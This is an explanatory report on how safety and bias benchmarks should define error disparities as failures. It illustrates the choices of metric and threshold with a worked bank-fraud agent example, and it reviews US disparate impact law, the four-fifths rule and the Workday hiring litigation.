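# Which Error Disparities Should Count as Failures in Safety and Bias Benchmarks

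## What is an error disparity, and what does a benchmark decide when it calls one a failure?

An error disparity is a difference between groups of people in how often an AI system makes a given kind of mistake. For example, a speech recognition system may make more errors transcribing one accent than another, or a fraud detector may wrongly flag customers from one neighbourhood more often than those from the next. Developers and auditors look for these differences with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a rule for scoring what the system does. Some benchmarks only produce a score. If a benchmark also labels systems as failing, its designers must decide which disparities count as failures, since almost any system will show some gap between almost any two groups.

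### An agent that freezes bank accounts

Suppose a bank runs an AI agent, a system built on a language model that can take actions as well as reply. The agent reviews accounts that the bank's monitoring has marked as suspicious and freezes those it classifies as stolen. It reviews 1,000 of these accounts in each of two customer groups, A and B. Both of its possible mistakes hurt the account holder. Freezing a legitimate account locks out the owner, who then cannot pay the rent, while leaving a stolen account open lets thieves empty it.

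| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious accounts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stolen accounts | 500 | 200 |
| Stolen accounts that the agent froze | 400 | 160 |
| Stolen accounts that it left open | 100 | 40 |
| Sound accounts | 500 | 800 |
| Sound accounts that the agent froze | 100 | 40 |
| Sound accounts that it left open | 400 | 760 |
| Base rate | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 0.50 | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 0.20 |
| False positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 0.20 | 40 ÷ 800 = 0.05 |
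| False negative rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 0.20 | 40 ÷ 200 = 0.20 |
| Precision | 400 ÷ 500 = 0.80 | 160 ÷ 200 = 0.80 |
| Overall rate of freezing | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 0.50 | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 0.20 |

The base rate is the share of a group's cases that need intervention, here the share of suspicious accounts that are actually stolen. The false positive rate is the share of cases needing no intervention in which the system intervenes, here the share of sound accounts it freezes. The false negative rate is the share of cases needing intervention in which the system does nothing, here the share of stolen accounts it leaves open. Precision, which many papers call positive predictive value, is the share of the system's interventions that were warranted, here the share of frozen accounts that were stolen. The overall freeze rate is the share of all the suspicious accounts that the system freezes, whether or not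 they were stolen.

Whether this agent looks fair depends on which row of the table you read. Among customers whose accounts have come under suspicion, an honest customer has a one-in-five risk of being locked out in group A and a one-in-twenty risk in group B, which looks like discrimination. The bank could answer that a freeze is equally reliable in both groups, since four in five frozen accounts really were stolen, and that the agent misses a fifth of thefts in each. All of these statements are true of the same 2,000 decisions. The missed thefts can also be measured in more than one way. *Aequitas*, an open-source toolkit for bias audits (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018), includes a false omission rate, which divides the missed cases by all the cases the system left alone. That rate is 100 in 500 for group A (0.20) and 40 in 800 for group B (0.05), a fourfold gap, even though the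 false negative rate is the same for both groups.

With base rates this far apart, no agent that freezes any accounts could make all four rows under the base rate equal across groups, so somebody has to choose among them. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that this choice looks technical but is really a disagreement about what fairness is, because equal error rates and equal precision express different ideas of fairness and have very different consequences for the people concerned.

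### Subtracting or dividing

After picking a row, the designer still has to express the gap as a single number. The literature has no standard way to do this. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) subtracts one group's rate from the other's, while *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) presents its group measures as ratios. For wrongful freezes, the difference is 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15, or fifteen extra freezes for every hundred sound accounts, and the ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4.

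*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) argues for ratios. Subtracting one rate from another ignores how common the mistake was, so it barely registers disparities in rare events. Rates of 0.004 and 0.001 differ by only 0.003, though one group suffers the mistake four times as often. Ratios also match the form of many legal standards, and epidemiologists have long used them under the name of relative risk. But the survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) reports that the computer scientist Indrė Žliobaitė advises against ratios because they are harder to interpret. *Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers* (2022) adds that they have no upper limit and can become meaninglessly large. If the agent had wrongly frozen one account in group B and ten in group A, the ratio would be 16, based on only eleven accounts.

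Another problem with ratios is that they depend on which outcome you compare. Sound accounts stay open 80% of the time in group A and 95% of the time in group B. The ratio of these rates is 0.84, which seems mild and is above the 0.80 that US agencies use as a rule of thumb for favourable outcomes. The ratio of the lockout rates, 20% and 5%, is 4. The difference is fifteen percentage points in both cases.

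Scanlan (2014), in *Race and Mortality Revisited*, shows how this can mislead anyone who tracks a gap over time. In a worked example, 20% of an advantaged group and 37% of a disadvantaged group fail a test. The examiners then lower the cutoff, and the failure rates fall to 5% and about 13%. The ratio of the failure rates rises from 1.85 to 2.60, but the ratio of the pass rates falls from 1.27 to 1.09, and the difference between the groups falls from 17 percentage points to 8. The groups themselves are unchanged. The example assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and Scanlan grants that real data will not always fit this pattern, but similar reversals do occur in practice. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, cite US infant mortality, where the gap between Black and white infants fell from 17.1 deaths per 1,000 births in 1950 to 9.1 in 1988. Over the same years,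 the Black rate went from 64% above the white rate to 107% above it.

A benchmark that used only ratios could score an agent lower after it improves. Suppose the bank improves its agent, and the rate of wrongful freezes falls from 0.20 to 0.10 in group A and from 0.05 to 0.02 in group B. Honest customers in both groups are better off, and the difference between the rates has shrunk from 15 percentage points to 8, but the ratio has risen from 4 to 5. Moonesinghe and Beckles recommend considering both measures, and they regard a smaller difference as some progress even when the ratio grows. Publishing both groups' rates is sensible because readers can then calculate either measure.

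### Groups as they come, and matched sets

The accounts in the table's groups A and B have different histories, and the groups contain different numbers of thieves. A matched set removes these differences because the tester copies one test case and changes only a signal of group membership, usually a name.

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built this way for hiring, lending and medical triage. Each invented profile comes in six copies, whose names suggest a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman, and the model judges each copy in a separate call, without seeing the others. Because everything else in the profile stays the same, a consistent difference in the decisions must come from the name. Applied to the bank, the method would also make the base rates equal, because thieves would hold the account in every copy or in none. If the agent froze one copy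 and left another open, one of those decisions would have to be wrong.

A name that suggests race also suggests social class, and some names are more familiar than others. When Morla and colleagues tested their names, perceived class tracked perceived race, so the benchmark measures a response to everything about a name, not only the race it suggests.

The two comparisons can give opposite results. Suppose the agent doesn't use names and freezes any suspicious account with a recent login from abroad. If customers in group A travel more, it will lock out more honest customers in that group. That rule alone could produce the fourfold gap in the table, but a matched-set test would find no gap. The reverse can also happen. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a model may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that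 the biases cancel and the overall rates are equal.

Civil rights groups want both kinds of test. In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations asked the US standards agency to have evaluations in high-stakes fields cover both disparate treatment, their term for different outputs for identical inputs, and disparate impact, the legal term for disproportionate harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face. A matched set can test for disparate treatment, but testing for disparate impact requires realistic cases in realistic proportions and a way to learn afterwards which accounts really were stolen.

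### Bias benchmarks, safety benchmarks and agents

Wang, Hertzmann and Russakovsky (2024), in *Benchmark suites instead of leaderboards for evaluating AI fairness*, describe a benchmark as a dataset together with a metric. Their example is BBQ, whose dataset consists of multiple-choice questions, such as whether a boy or a girl is more likely to struggle with maths, and whose metric tracks how often a model picks the stereotyped answer. Benchmarks are popular partly because they require few resources. NIST's January 2026 announcement of its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

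*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) draws a distinction that helps to separate safety benchmarks from bias benchmarks. Some outputs, such as slurs, are harmful individually, while others do harm only in aggregate. There is nothing wrong with the sentence "he was a doctor", but a model that makes nearly every doctor a man has a problem that shows only across many outputs. When outputs are harmful individually, it makes sense to count them and try to reduce their number. Most safety benchmarks work this way, for example by counting how often a model helps with a request it should have refused. Aggregate harm has to be measured by comparing groups, as bias benchmarks do. Of the 17 language-model benchmarks that Rauh and colleagues catalogued, only four dealt with individually harmful outputs.

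Safety and bias benchmarks are less distinct than they look, because anyone can split a safety score by group. Across all 2,000 accounts, the bank's agent wrongly freezes 140 of 1,300 sound accounts, about 11%, and misses 140 of 700 thefts, or 20%. A safety benchmark might report only those two figures, and readers couldn't tell from them that the risk of a wrongful freeze is four times as high in one group as in the other.

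Morla and colleagues note that the best-known agent benchmarks, such as WebArena for web browsing and SWE-bench for software repairs, test whether an agent completes its task but never vary who the task concerns, while the established bias benchmarks grade text. These benchmarks could therefore miss a model that gives even-handed answers but acts unevenly. Morla and colleagues call this masking, and it remains a conjecture because the four models they tested did not show it in the form they had predicted. Their own benchmark does not test real actions either, since the model only announces a decision or asks for more information, and no tool runs.

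### Goods and words

Researchers also distinguish two kinds of harm that a biased system can do. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman et al., 2023) describes allocational harm as unfairly depriving members of a social group of opportunities or resources, such as a job or a loan, and representational harm as lowering a group's standing by damaging how people see it. The paper's examples of representational harm come from search engines, which returned more pictures of men than of women for "doctor" and returned pornographic sites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls".

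Representational harm is the harder of the two to define. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) sorts it by what an utterance does. Stereotyping treats the members of a group as alike, as different from everyone else, and as authentic members only if they fit the description. A flattering generalisation can do this as well as an insulting one. Demeaning language sets a group apart to lower its standing. Erasure denies differences that matter to people, as when someone insists that bisexuality does not exist. None of these has an obvious false negative rate, because there is no fact, such as whether a theft occurred, that the system got wrong.

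Frozen accounts are plainly a matter of allocation, as are most cases where error rates are the natural measure. But a test can fail to measure allocation if it scores a model's outputs and ignores the decisions people base on them. Cyberey and colleagues had ten language models rate job applicants and student essays, simulated the selection of a few top candidates from each pool, and checked whether common bias scores predicted which groups lost out. For essays, the usual score, the difference between two groups' average ratings, had a correlation of 0.89 with the selection gaps. For job applicants the correlation was 0.13, not distinguishable from zero. The average can miss these gaps because it includes every candidate, while only the top few are selected. A simple alternative compares every pair of candidates from the two groups and counts how often the model ranks each group's candidate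 higher. Its correlation for job applicants was 0.86.

### Four decisions

To define a failure, a benchmark's designer has to decide which errors to count, what to compare, how much weight to give each error and how large a gap to allow. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's trial, which had language models recommend houses to buyers, the highest-stakes choices came at the start, in defining what to measure and why. A bad choice there is hard to repair later. Black and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, present four case studies in which a discriminatory system can pass a popular kind of test and go into use.

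Which type of error matters depends on what the system is for. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) uses hiring as an example. An employer afraid of missing strong candidates will care about recall (one minus the false negative rate), while one who wants to screen out weak candidates will care about precision. Saleiro and colleagues suggest looking at false positives when an intervention could hurt people and at false negatives when it mostly helps them. That is good advice for housing inspections that end in fines or for offers of rent assistance, but it doesn't settle the bank's case, because the same freeze can help one customer and hurt another.

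Comparing groups means choosing whether to use matched sets or the groups as they are, whether to subtract the rates or take their ratio, and which group to use as the reference. Saleiro and colleagues allow the reference to be the largest group, a historically favoured group, or the group with the lowest rate.

Benchmarks often weight disparities without saying so. The composite score in AgentFairBench is the plain average of three measures of disparity, and weighting them equally is also a judgement about their importance. Morla and colleagues publish the components beside the composite and don't average across hiring, lending and triage, because they consider the harms not comparable. Wang and colleagues object to single fairness scores more generally, since a model can raise its average by improving on one harm while getting worse on another. At the bank, a designer who regards a lockout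 as a brief nuisance and a theft as a disaster will give little weight to the table's one gap in error rates. If lockouts last for weeks, that gap may be the most important figure in the table.

The last decision is where to set the pass mark. Ferrara describes the usual routine as choosing a metric, computing one number on the test data and comparing it with a fixed threshold. In the toolkit of Saleiro and colleagues, the user sets the threshold with a parameter τ between 0 and 1, and a disparity counts as fair if the ratio lies between τ and 1/τ. The bank's agent has a ratio of 1 for false negatives and 4 for false positives. At τ = 0.8, the acceptable range is 0.8 to 1.25, so the agent passes on false negatives and fails on false positives. At τ = 0.2, the range is 0.2 to 5, so the same agent passes on both.

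## What does US employment law do once it finds a disparity?

US employment law treats a disparity as a reason to question the employer, but an employer can still win even if the disparity is large. The main federal statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, forbids employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, where a neutral rule harms one group more than others. In a disparate impact case, the court asks which practice produced the disparity, whether the job required that practice, and whether an alternative would have worked as well with a smaller disparity.

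The disparity is usually a difference in outcomes, such as the share of each group's applicants who get hired, and a court can find one without knowing whether any rejection was a mistake. In the bank example, the nearest equivalent is the overall freeze rate, which is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. Whether the agent froze the right accounts comes up later, when the bank has to justify using the agent. Title VII doesn't apply to bank customers, but a benchmark designer can ask its questions in the same order.

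### From Griggs to the Act of 1991

The doctrine began with the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* At the company's plant in North Carolina, Black employees had worked only in the labour department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the operating departments. Duke Power required a high school diploma from recruits to the operating departments, and it added aptitude tests on the day Title VII took effect in 1965. The 1960 census had found that 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Employees who had joined the operating departments earlier, without a diploma or a test, were doing the work well.

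The lower courts found no intent to discriminate behind these requirements. The Supreme Court still ruled against the company, because neither requirement had a proven connection to doing the job and because the Court read Title VII as applying to the consequences of employment practices as well as the motives for them.

In 1989 the Court made such cases harder to win with *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*. An employer then only had to produce some evidence of a business reason, and the workers had to persuade the court that the reason was inadequate. Congress put the burden of proof back on the employer in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which also wrote disparate impact into the text of Title VII for the first time. Even the doctrine's critics agree on the resulting steps. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by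 the Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch, attacks how agencies have applied the steps but sets them out in the usual order.

| Question for the court | Who must prove it | Nearest equivalent in a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Does a particular practice cause a disparity? | The claimant | Change one component and rerun the same cases |
| Is the practice job related and consistent with business necessity? | The employer | Show that the signals the system uses predict what it is supposed to detect |
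| Does the employer refuse an equally effective alternative with less impact? | The claimant | Compare the system with others that do the task as well |

A claimant who wins can get back pay or a court order changing the practice, but not the compensatory and punitive damages available for intentional discrimination.

### Which practice caused the gap?

In *Wards Cove*, a case about salmon canneries in Alaska, most of the cannery workers were nonwhite and most of the workers in the other, better-paid jobs were white. An appeals court ruled that those figures were enough to make the company defend itself. The Supreme Court disagreed and required the workers to identify the practice that caused the disparity. It reasoned that a workforce can become unbalanced for many innocent reasons, and that an employer who had to answer for every imbalance might adopt racial quotas. Congress kept that requirement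 in 1991 but allowed courts to treat a whole decision process as one practice if the claimant shows that its elements can't be separated for analysis.

An employer can't excuse a disparity at one step of a selection process by pointing to its overall results. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and about 80% of white candidates passed a written exam for promotion to supervisor. The state then promoted a larger share of its Black candidates than of its white ones, and argued that this made up for the disparity on the exam. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the people who had failed the exam had already lost their chance at promotion.

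Benchmarks usually score the finished system, much as the appeals court looked at the finished workforce. To find the cause of a gap, testers have to examine the system's parts separately. At the bank, they could rerun the same 2,000 accounts with foreign logins hidden, then with another underlying model, then with different instructions, and see which change affects the gap. A claimant can't do this with a real employer, because past applicants can't apply again. These tests won't always isolate a single cause, because a language model may respond to two signals only when they occur together. The 1991 exception seems the right precedent for that case. Under it, the benchmark designer can attribute the gap to the whole agent without first explaining how it works.

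The causation requirement also helps show why error rates are useful. Most of the gap in how often the bank's agent freezes accounts reflects where the thefts occurred, but the agent itself causes the wrongful freezes.

### Was there a good reason for the practice?

Title VII does not define "job related" or "business necessity", and much of the present dispute is about how strict a standard they set. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures contain the fullest official explanation of the standard. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, adopted them with three other agencies in 1978. Under the guidelines, an employer whose selection procedure has a disparate impact should validate it, which means gathering evidence that the procedure measures something the job requires. The employer might show that scores predict job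 performance, that the test is a fair sample of the work (a typing test for a typist, say), or that it measures a trait the job depends on.

For the bank's agent, the obvious evidence is that its freezes predict account theft. Thieves controlled 35% of the suspicious accounts but 80% of those the agent froze, so its freezes are far from arbitrary.

That figure does not justify every signal the agent uses. Suppose a foreign login is good evidence of theft for customers who rarely travel but no evidence for those who fly every month. Averaged over all customers, the signal would look valid, but for frequent flyers it would only cause lockouts. The 1978 guidelines describe a similar problem under the heading of fairness, where one group tends to get lower scores but the difference is not reflected in its members' job performance. A benchmark can test for this by checking how well each signal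 predicts theft within each group, if it has enough cases and reliable data on which accounts were stolen.

### Could another system do as well with a smaller gap?

Even after the employer justifies the practice, the claimant can win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer equally well with less disparity. Claimants rarely won this way when tests were on paper, because they had to come up with another test and prove that it worked. With machine learning, a developer can train hundreds of models on the same data and measure the disparity of each.

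Many of these models will be about equally accurate. Two models can have the same overall accuracy but get different cases wrong. Arbitrary training choices, such as a model's random starting values and the order in which it sees the examples, can change its decisions on borderline cases while barely changing its overall accuracy. If the borderline cases it gets wrong come mostly from one group, its mistakes can fall mostly on that group. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) points out that developers can therefore often use disparities to choose among models without giving up accuracy.

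Suppose the bank trains a second agent and runs it on the same 2,000 accounts.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen accounts frozen, group A | 400 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| Stolen accounts frozen, group B | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Sound accounts frozen, group A | 100 of 500 (20%) | 70 of 500 (14%) |
| Sound accounts frozen, group B | 40 of 800 (5%) | 70 of 800 (about 9%) |
| Mistakes of both kinds | 280 of 2,000 | 280 of 2,000 |
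| Precision, group A | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Precision, group B | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Both agents catch the same number of thefts and make the same number of mistakes, but the gap in wrongful freezes falls from 15 percentage points with the first to about 5 with the second. A bank that never trained the second agent would not have known that most of the first one's gap was avoidable. However, the second agent locks out thirty more honest customers in group B, and its freezes are now less reliable there than in group A, which makes it the more discriminatory of the two when judged by precision.

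Black, Koepke and colleagues (2023), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that companies using predictive models in fields such as hiring, lending and housing should have a legal duty to make a reasonable search for alternatives like this. They reason that the company has the data and models, which a rejected applicant lacks.

It is less clear how far such a search can go. In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024), Gillis, Meursault and Ustun developed a method that searches simple linear models for the smallest possible gap in error rates at a required level of performance. It either finds a better model or certifies that none of that type exists. Nobody can certify this for the large networks behind AI agents. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas point out that a model that looks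 better on the data used to choose it may lose its advantage on new cases. They conclude that a purely numerical definition of an acceptable alternative won't work, and that the law needs a standard of reasonableness. They also show that the search is computationally hard in the worst case, though they regard this as a weak obstacle in practice.

Under the 1991 Act, an employer may not adjust test scores or use different cutoffs according to race or sex. The alternative it uses to close a gap must therefore apply the same rule to everyone.

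A benchmark that tests many systems on the same cases already provides some of the evidence a claimant would need. If another agent stops as many thefts at a similar cost with a much smaller gap, the first agent's gap is hard to excuse. The lack of a better agent is weaker evidence that the gap is excusable, since it may only mean that nobody has looked for one.

### What may an employer do about the results?

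In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court limited employers' ability to discard test results because of a racial disparity. New Haven, Connecticut, had tested 118 firefighters for promotion to lieutenant or captain. Black and Hispanic candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates, and no Black candidate scored high enough for immediate promotion. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. A group of mostly white firefighters sued, and the Court held 5–4 that the city had discriminated against them because of their race.

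Under *Ricci*, an employer that wants to discard test results because of their racial pattern needs a strong basis in evidence that keeping them would make it liable. The racial gap in New Haven's results was large enough to support the first step of a claim. But the city would have been liable only if the exams were not job related or if it had refused an equally good alternative with less impact, and the majority found no strong evidence of either. Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, thought the city had good reason to doubt whether the exams identified the best officers, and that dropping a doubtful test is not the same as favouring a race.

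The *Ricci* majority left employers more freedom before a test takes place, when they may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues from this that *Ricci* does not stop a company from auditing an algorithm and changing it for future applicants, because those applicants have no results to lose yet. A developer who finds a disparity during testing and retrains the agent before release is in roughly the same position. The rule also suggests that benchmark designers should choose their metric and pass mark before they see which systems fail, because discarding an unwelcome result afterwards is much harder to defend.

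### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

In April 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that its 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional. The Office reasoned that nearly every hiring method affects some group more than another, so an employer that can be liable for the effect alone has reason to watch the racial totals and adjust its decisions to them. The Constitution bars the government from discriminating by race, and on this view it also bars the government from pushing employers to do so. The opinion's main example is New Haven's decision.

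The opinion would keep disparate impact, but only as a way of detecting hidden intent. An employer would be liable only when the circumstances make intentional discrimination significantly likely. This approach comes from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act similarly. Three corrections to the EEOC's approach follow.

The largest change concerns business necessity. An employer would have to show only that a practice is a reasonable or helpful way of serving a valid purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and diploma requirements would count as job related from the start, and an employer could be liable only for an arbitrary practice with no plausible connection to the job. The opinion therefore rejects the guidelines' validation rules, which list between 19 and 34 essential items of documentation depending on the kind of study. From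 the beginning of a lawsuit, a claimant would also have to name the practice and give facts suggesting that it, and not something outside the employer's control, caused the gap. A claimant who proposed an alternative would have to prove that it is just as effective once its costs are included, and the employer would win if that were reasonably debatable.

For the bank, the correction on business necessity would matter most. The bank could defend the foreign-login signal by saying that thieves often log in from abroad, and it would not need data on how well the signal works for customers who travel. A claimant could satisfy the correction on alternatives more easily with software than with firefighters' exams, because a claimant with access to the system could point to a second model with the same measured accuracy. The bank could still reply that the second model costs more to run, or that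 the two models would not stay equally accurate.

Defenders of the doctrine had made most of their counterarguments before the opinion came out. They start with the text of the 1991 Act, which does not require intent for disparate impact claims and treats them separately from claims of intentional discrimination. Congress also said that one purpose of the Act was to restore the meaning that "business necessity" had in *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*. That purpose is hard to reconcile with a test of mere reasonableness, since even *Wards Cove* asked whether a practice served the employer's legitimate goals in a significant way. Defenders also note that Duke Power lost *Griggs* although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that there was at least a serious risk of intent in that case, given the plant's history of segregation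 and when the company introduced its tests.

On the constitutional question, defenders distinguish noticing race from deciding by race. An employer who replaces a useless test with a better one still judges every applicant by the same standard, even if a racial gap drew attention to the test. Defenders can also cite the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Inclusive Communities*, which accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and said they could help counter unconscious prejudice as well as disguised hostility. The opinion relies on the same decision, because the Court also warned that liability for a statistical gap alone would raise serious constitutional questions.

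The defenders have the better reading of what Congress meant by business necessity. But the Court expressly left the constitutional argument undecided in *Ricci*, and *Callais* suggests the present justices may be receptive to it.

### What remains in force

The opinion guides federal agencies, but courts don't have to follow it. It can't repeal a statute, so the disparate impact provisions of Title VII are still law. Workers can sue under them after filing a charge with the EEOC, whether or not the commission supports the case. The opinion expressly doesn't cover disparate impact claims about age, which come under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Those claims were already harder to win, because an employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Under the opinion, statistics can still help to prove a pattern of intentional discrimination.

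State law is also unaffected, and some states have added to it. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) describes an Illinois law, in force since January 2026, that prohibits employers from using AI in employment decisions where it has a discriminatory effect. In Connecticut, since October 2026, an employer can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by saying that an automated tool was involved. The state's human rights commission may take anti-bias testing into account, but testing doesn't guarantee protection. Employers in both states still have a reason to measure disparities, whatever the EEOC does.

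The 1978 guidelines were still in effect when the Justice Department published its opinion. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC sent a proposal to rescind them to the White House for review in October 2026. As of early December, there was no report that the rescission had taken effect. The EEOC has also voted to rescind its separate guidance on arrest and conviction records. If the 1978 guidelines are rescinded, employers will lose the official source of the four-fifths rule and of the validation standards, but the statute's three steps will remain.

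### Worse off than whom?

People need a baseline to show that a group was harmed before they can ask what caused the harm. The Supreme Court may soon say more about baselines in a case about schools. In October 2026 it agreed to hear a challenge to how Montgomery County, Maryland, selects pupils for its magnet programmes. The challengers say the county changed its admissions to reduce the number of Asian American pupils. They are claiming intentional discrimination under the Constitution, not suing under Title VII, but courts treat a disparate effect as evidence of intent, so they have to decide what the effect is.

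Whether a court finds a disparity can depend on which comparison it uses, as an earlier case in the same federal circuit shows. Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia, dropped its entrance exam in 2020, and the share of its offers that went to Asian American applicants fell from 73% to 54%. The appeals court compared their share of offers under the new system with their share of applicants, which was about 49%. It found no disparate impact because they still did better than other applicants on average. A dissenting judge instead compared their share of offers with the previous year's. When the Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2024, Justice Alito objected that the appeals court's reasoning would allow deliberate discrimination against any group that remained successful.

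The bank's two agents raise the same problem. When the bank switches to the second agent, the rate of wrongful freezes in group B rises from 5% to about 9%, but group A's rate is still higher, at 14%. A benchmark that compares groups within one version of a system will show a disadvantage for A, and one that compares each group with the previous version will show a harm to B. Both comparisons are valid, and a designer who wants to judge changes to a system needs both and has to say which of them can make a system fail the benchmark.

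### Mobley v. Workday

The leading test of these rules on AI is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023 after he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and was rejected for all of them. The court has dismissed claims of intentional discrimination but allowed disparate impact claims to proceed, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026). Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its tools look at qualifications, not protected traits, and that its customers decide whom to reject.

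On 16 May 2025, the federal court for the Northern District of California (2025) provisionally allowed applicants to join the age claim as a group. It reasoned that Mobley had alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's AI recommendation system to score and sort applicants. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that on 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software uses signs of disability such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

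The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 for permission to sue on behalf of much larger classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, which raise the same problem as *Wards Cove*. Workday says the plaintiffs are challenging three features that two companies built and trained on different data, and that each employer turns the features on and configures them for itself. If the judge agrees, there may be no single practice for thousands of people to challenge together.

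Workday also disputes causation. It says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation, and could not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include ages. It adds that the applicants who gave statements describe the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That last comparison proves less than it seems to, because most applications would fail with or without the AI features. By the plaintiffs' figures, employers received 356 million applications through Workday's system in 2024 and made about 27 million offers. A better test would compare how often applicants from each group advance at employers that use a feature and at similar employers that don't.

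Judge Lin will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software caused a disparity, so the case has not moved past the first of the three steps.

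## What do legal thresholds for disparity measure, and where do they mislead?

To pass the first of the three steps, a claimant must show a gap that a court will take seriously. US agencies and courts judge gaps with two kinds of numerical test. The four-fifths rule measures how large the gap is, while tests of statistical significance measure how unlikely a gap that large would be by chance alone.

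### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from the EEOC's 1978 guidelines. The employer works out each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who get the job or promotion, and divides it by the highest group's rate. The result is the impact ratio. Federal agencies will generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for disparate impact, and generally won't if the ratio is higher. At the bank, the favourable outcome is an open account. The agent leaves open 50% of the suspicious accounts in group A and 80% in group B, so the impact ratio is 0.625, well below the 0.8 threshold.

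"Generally" leaves room for exceptions. The agencies can find adverse impact in a smaller gap if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. They may not count a larger gap if it comes from small numbers and isn't statistically significant, or if a recruiting drive has brought in an unusual pool of applicants. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies can look at a longer period or at results from the same procedure elsewhere. If an employer keeps no records, they may infer adverse impact from the missing data when the group is underrepresented in the job.

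Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the rule's 80% threshold to guidance that California issued in 1972, but they found no official explanation for the figure. According to an anecdotal account, the drafters wanted a statistical test but settled for a simpler rule because they knew the state's enforcement staff couldn't run one. They chose 80% as a compromise between those who favoured 70% and those who favoured 90%. By 1974, federal officials were using the rule to decide which employers to examine more closely. By 1978, the EEOC had as many as 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to find the serious ones. The federal agencies stated at the time that they did not intend the rule as a legal definition.

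Employers paid close attention to it anyway. An employer whose test had adverse impact had to validate it, a technical and expensive process that employers above the threshold could usually avoid. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines, and its agenda projected that the change would take effect in January 2027, but other agencies could still apply them.

Whether an employer meets the four-fifths threshold depends heavily on how selective it is. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first has an impact ratio of 0.75, below the threshold of 0.8. The second has a ratio of 0.81 and meets the threshold, even though its gap in hiring rates is 17 percentage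 points, compared with half a point for the first.

### Two or three standard deviations

Courts have mostly preferred to ask whether chance could explain a gap. The usual threshold comes from *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a Supreme Court case about grand juries in Hidalgo County, Texas. Mexican Americans were 79% of the county's population but only 339 of the 870 people summoned over eleven years, when random selection would have produced about 688. A standard deviation measures how far a count typically strays from its expected value by chance. Here it was about 12, so the shortfall of 349 was 29 standard deviations. The Court said in a footnote that a social scientist would doubt that a drawing was random if the difference exceeded "two or three standard deviations".

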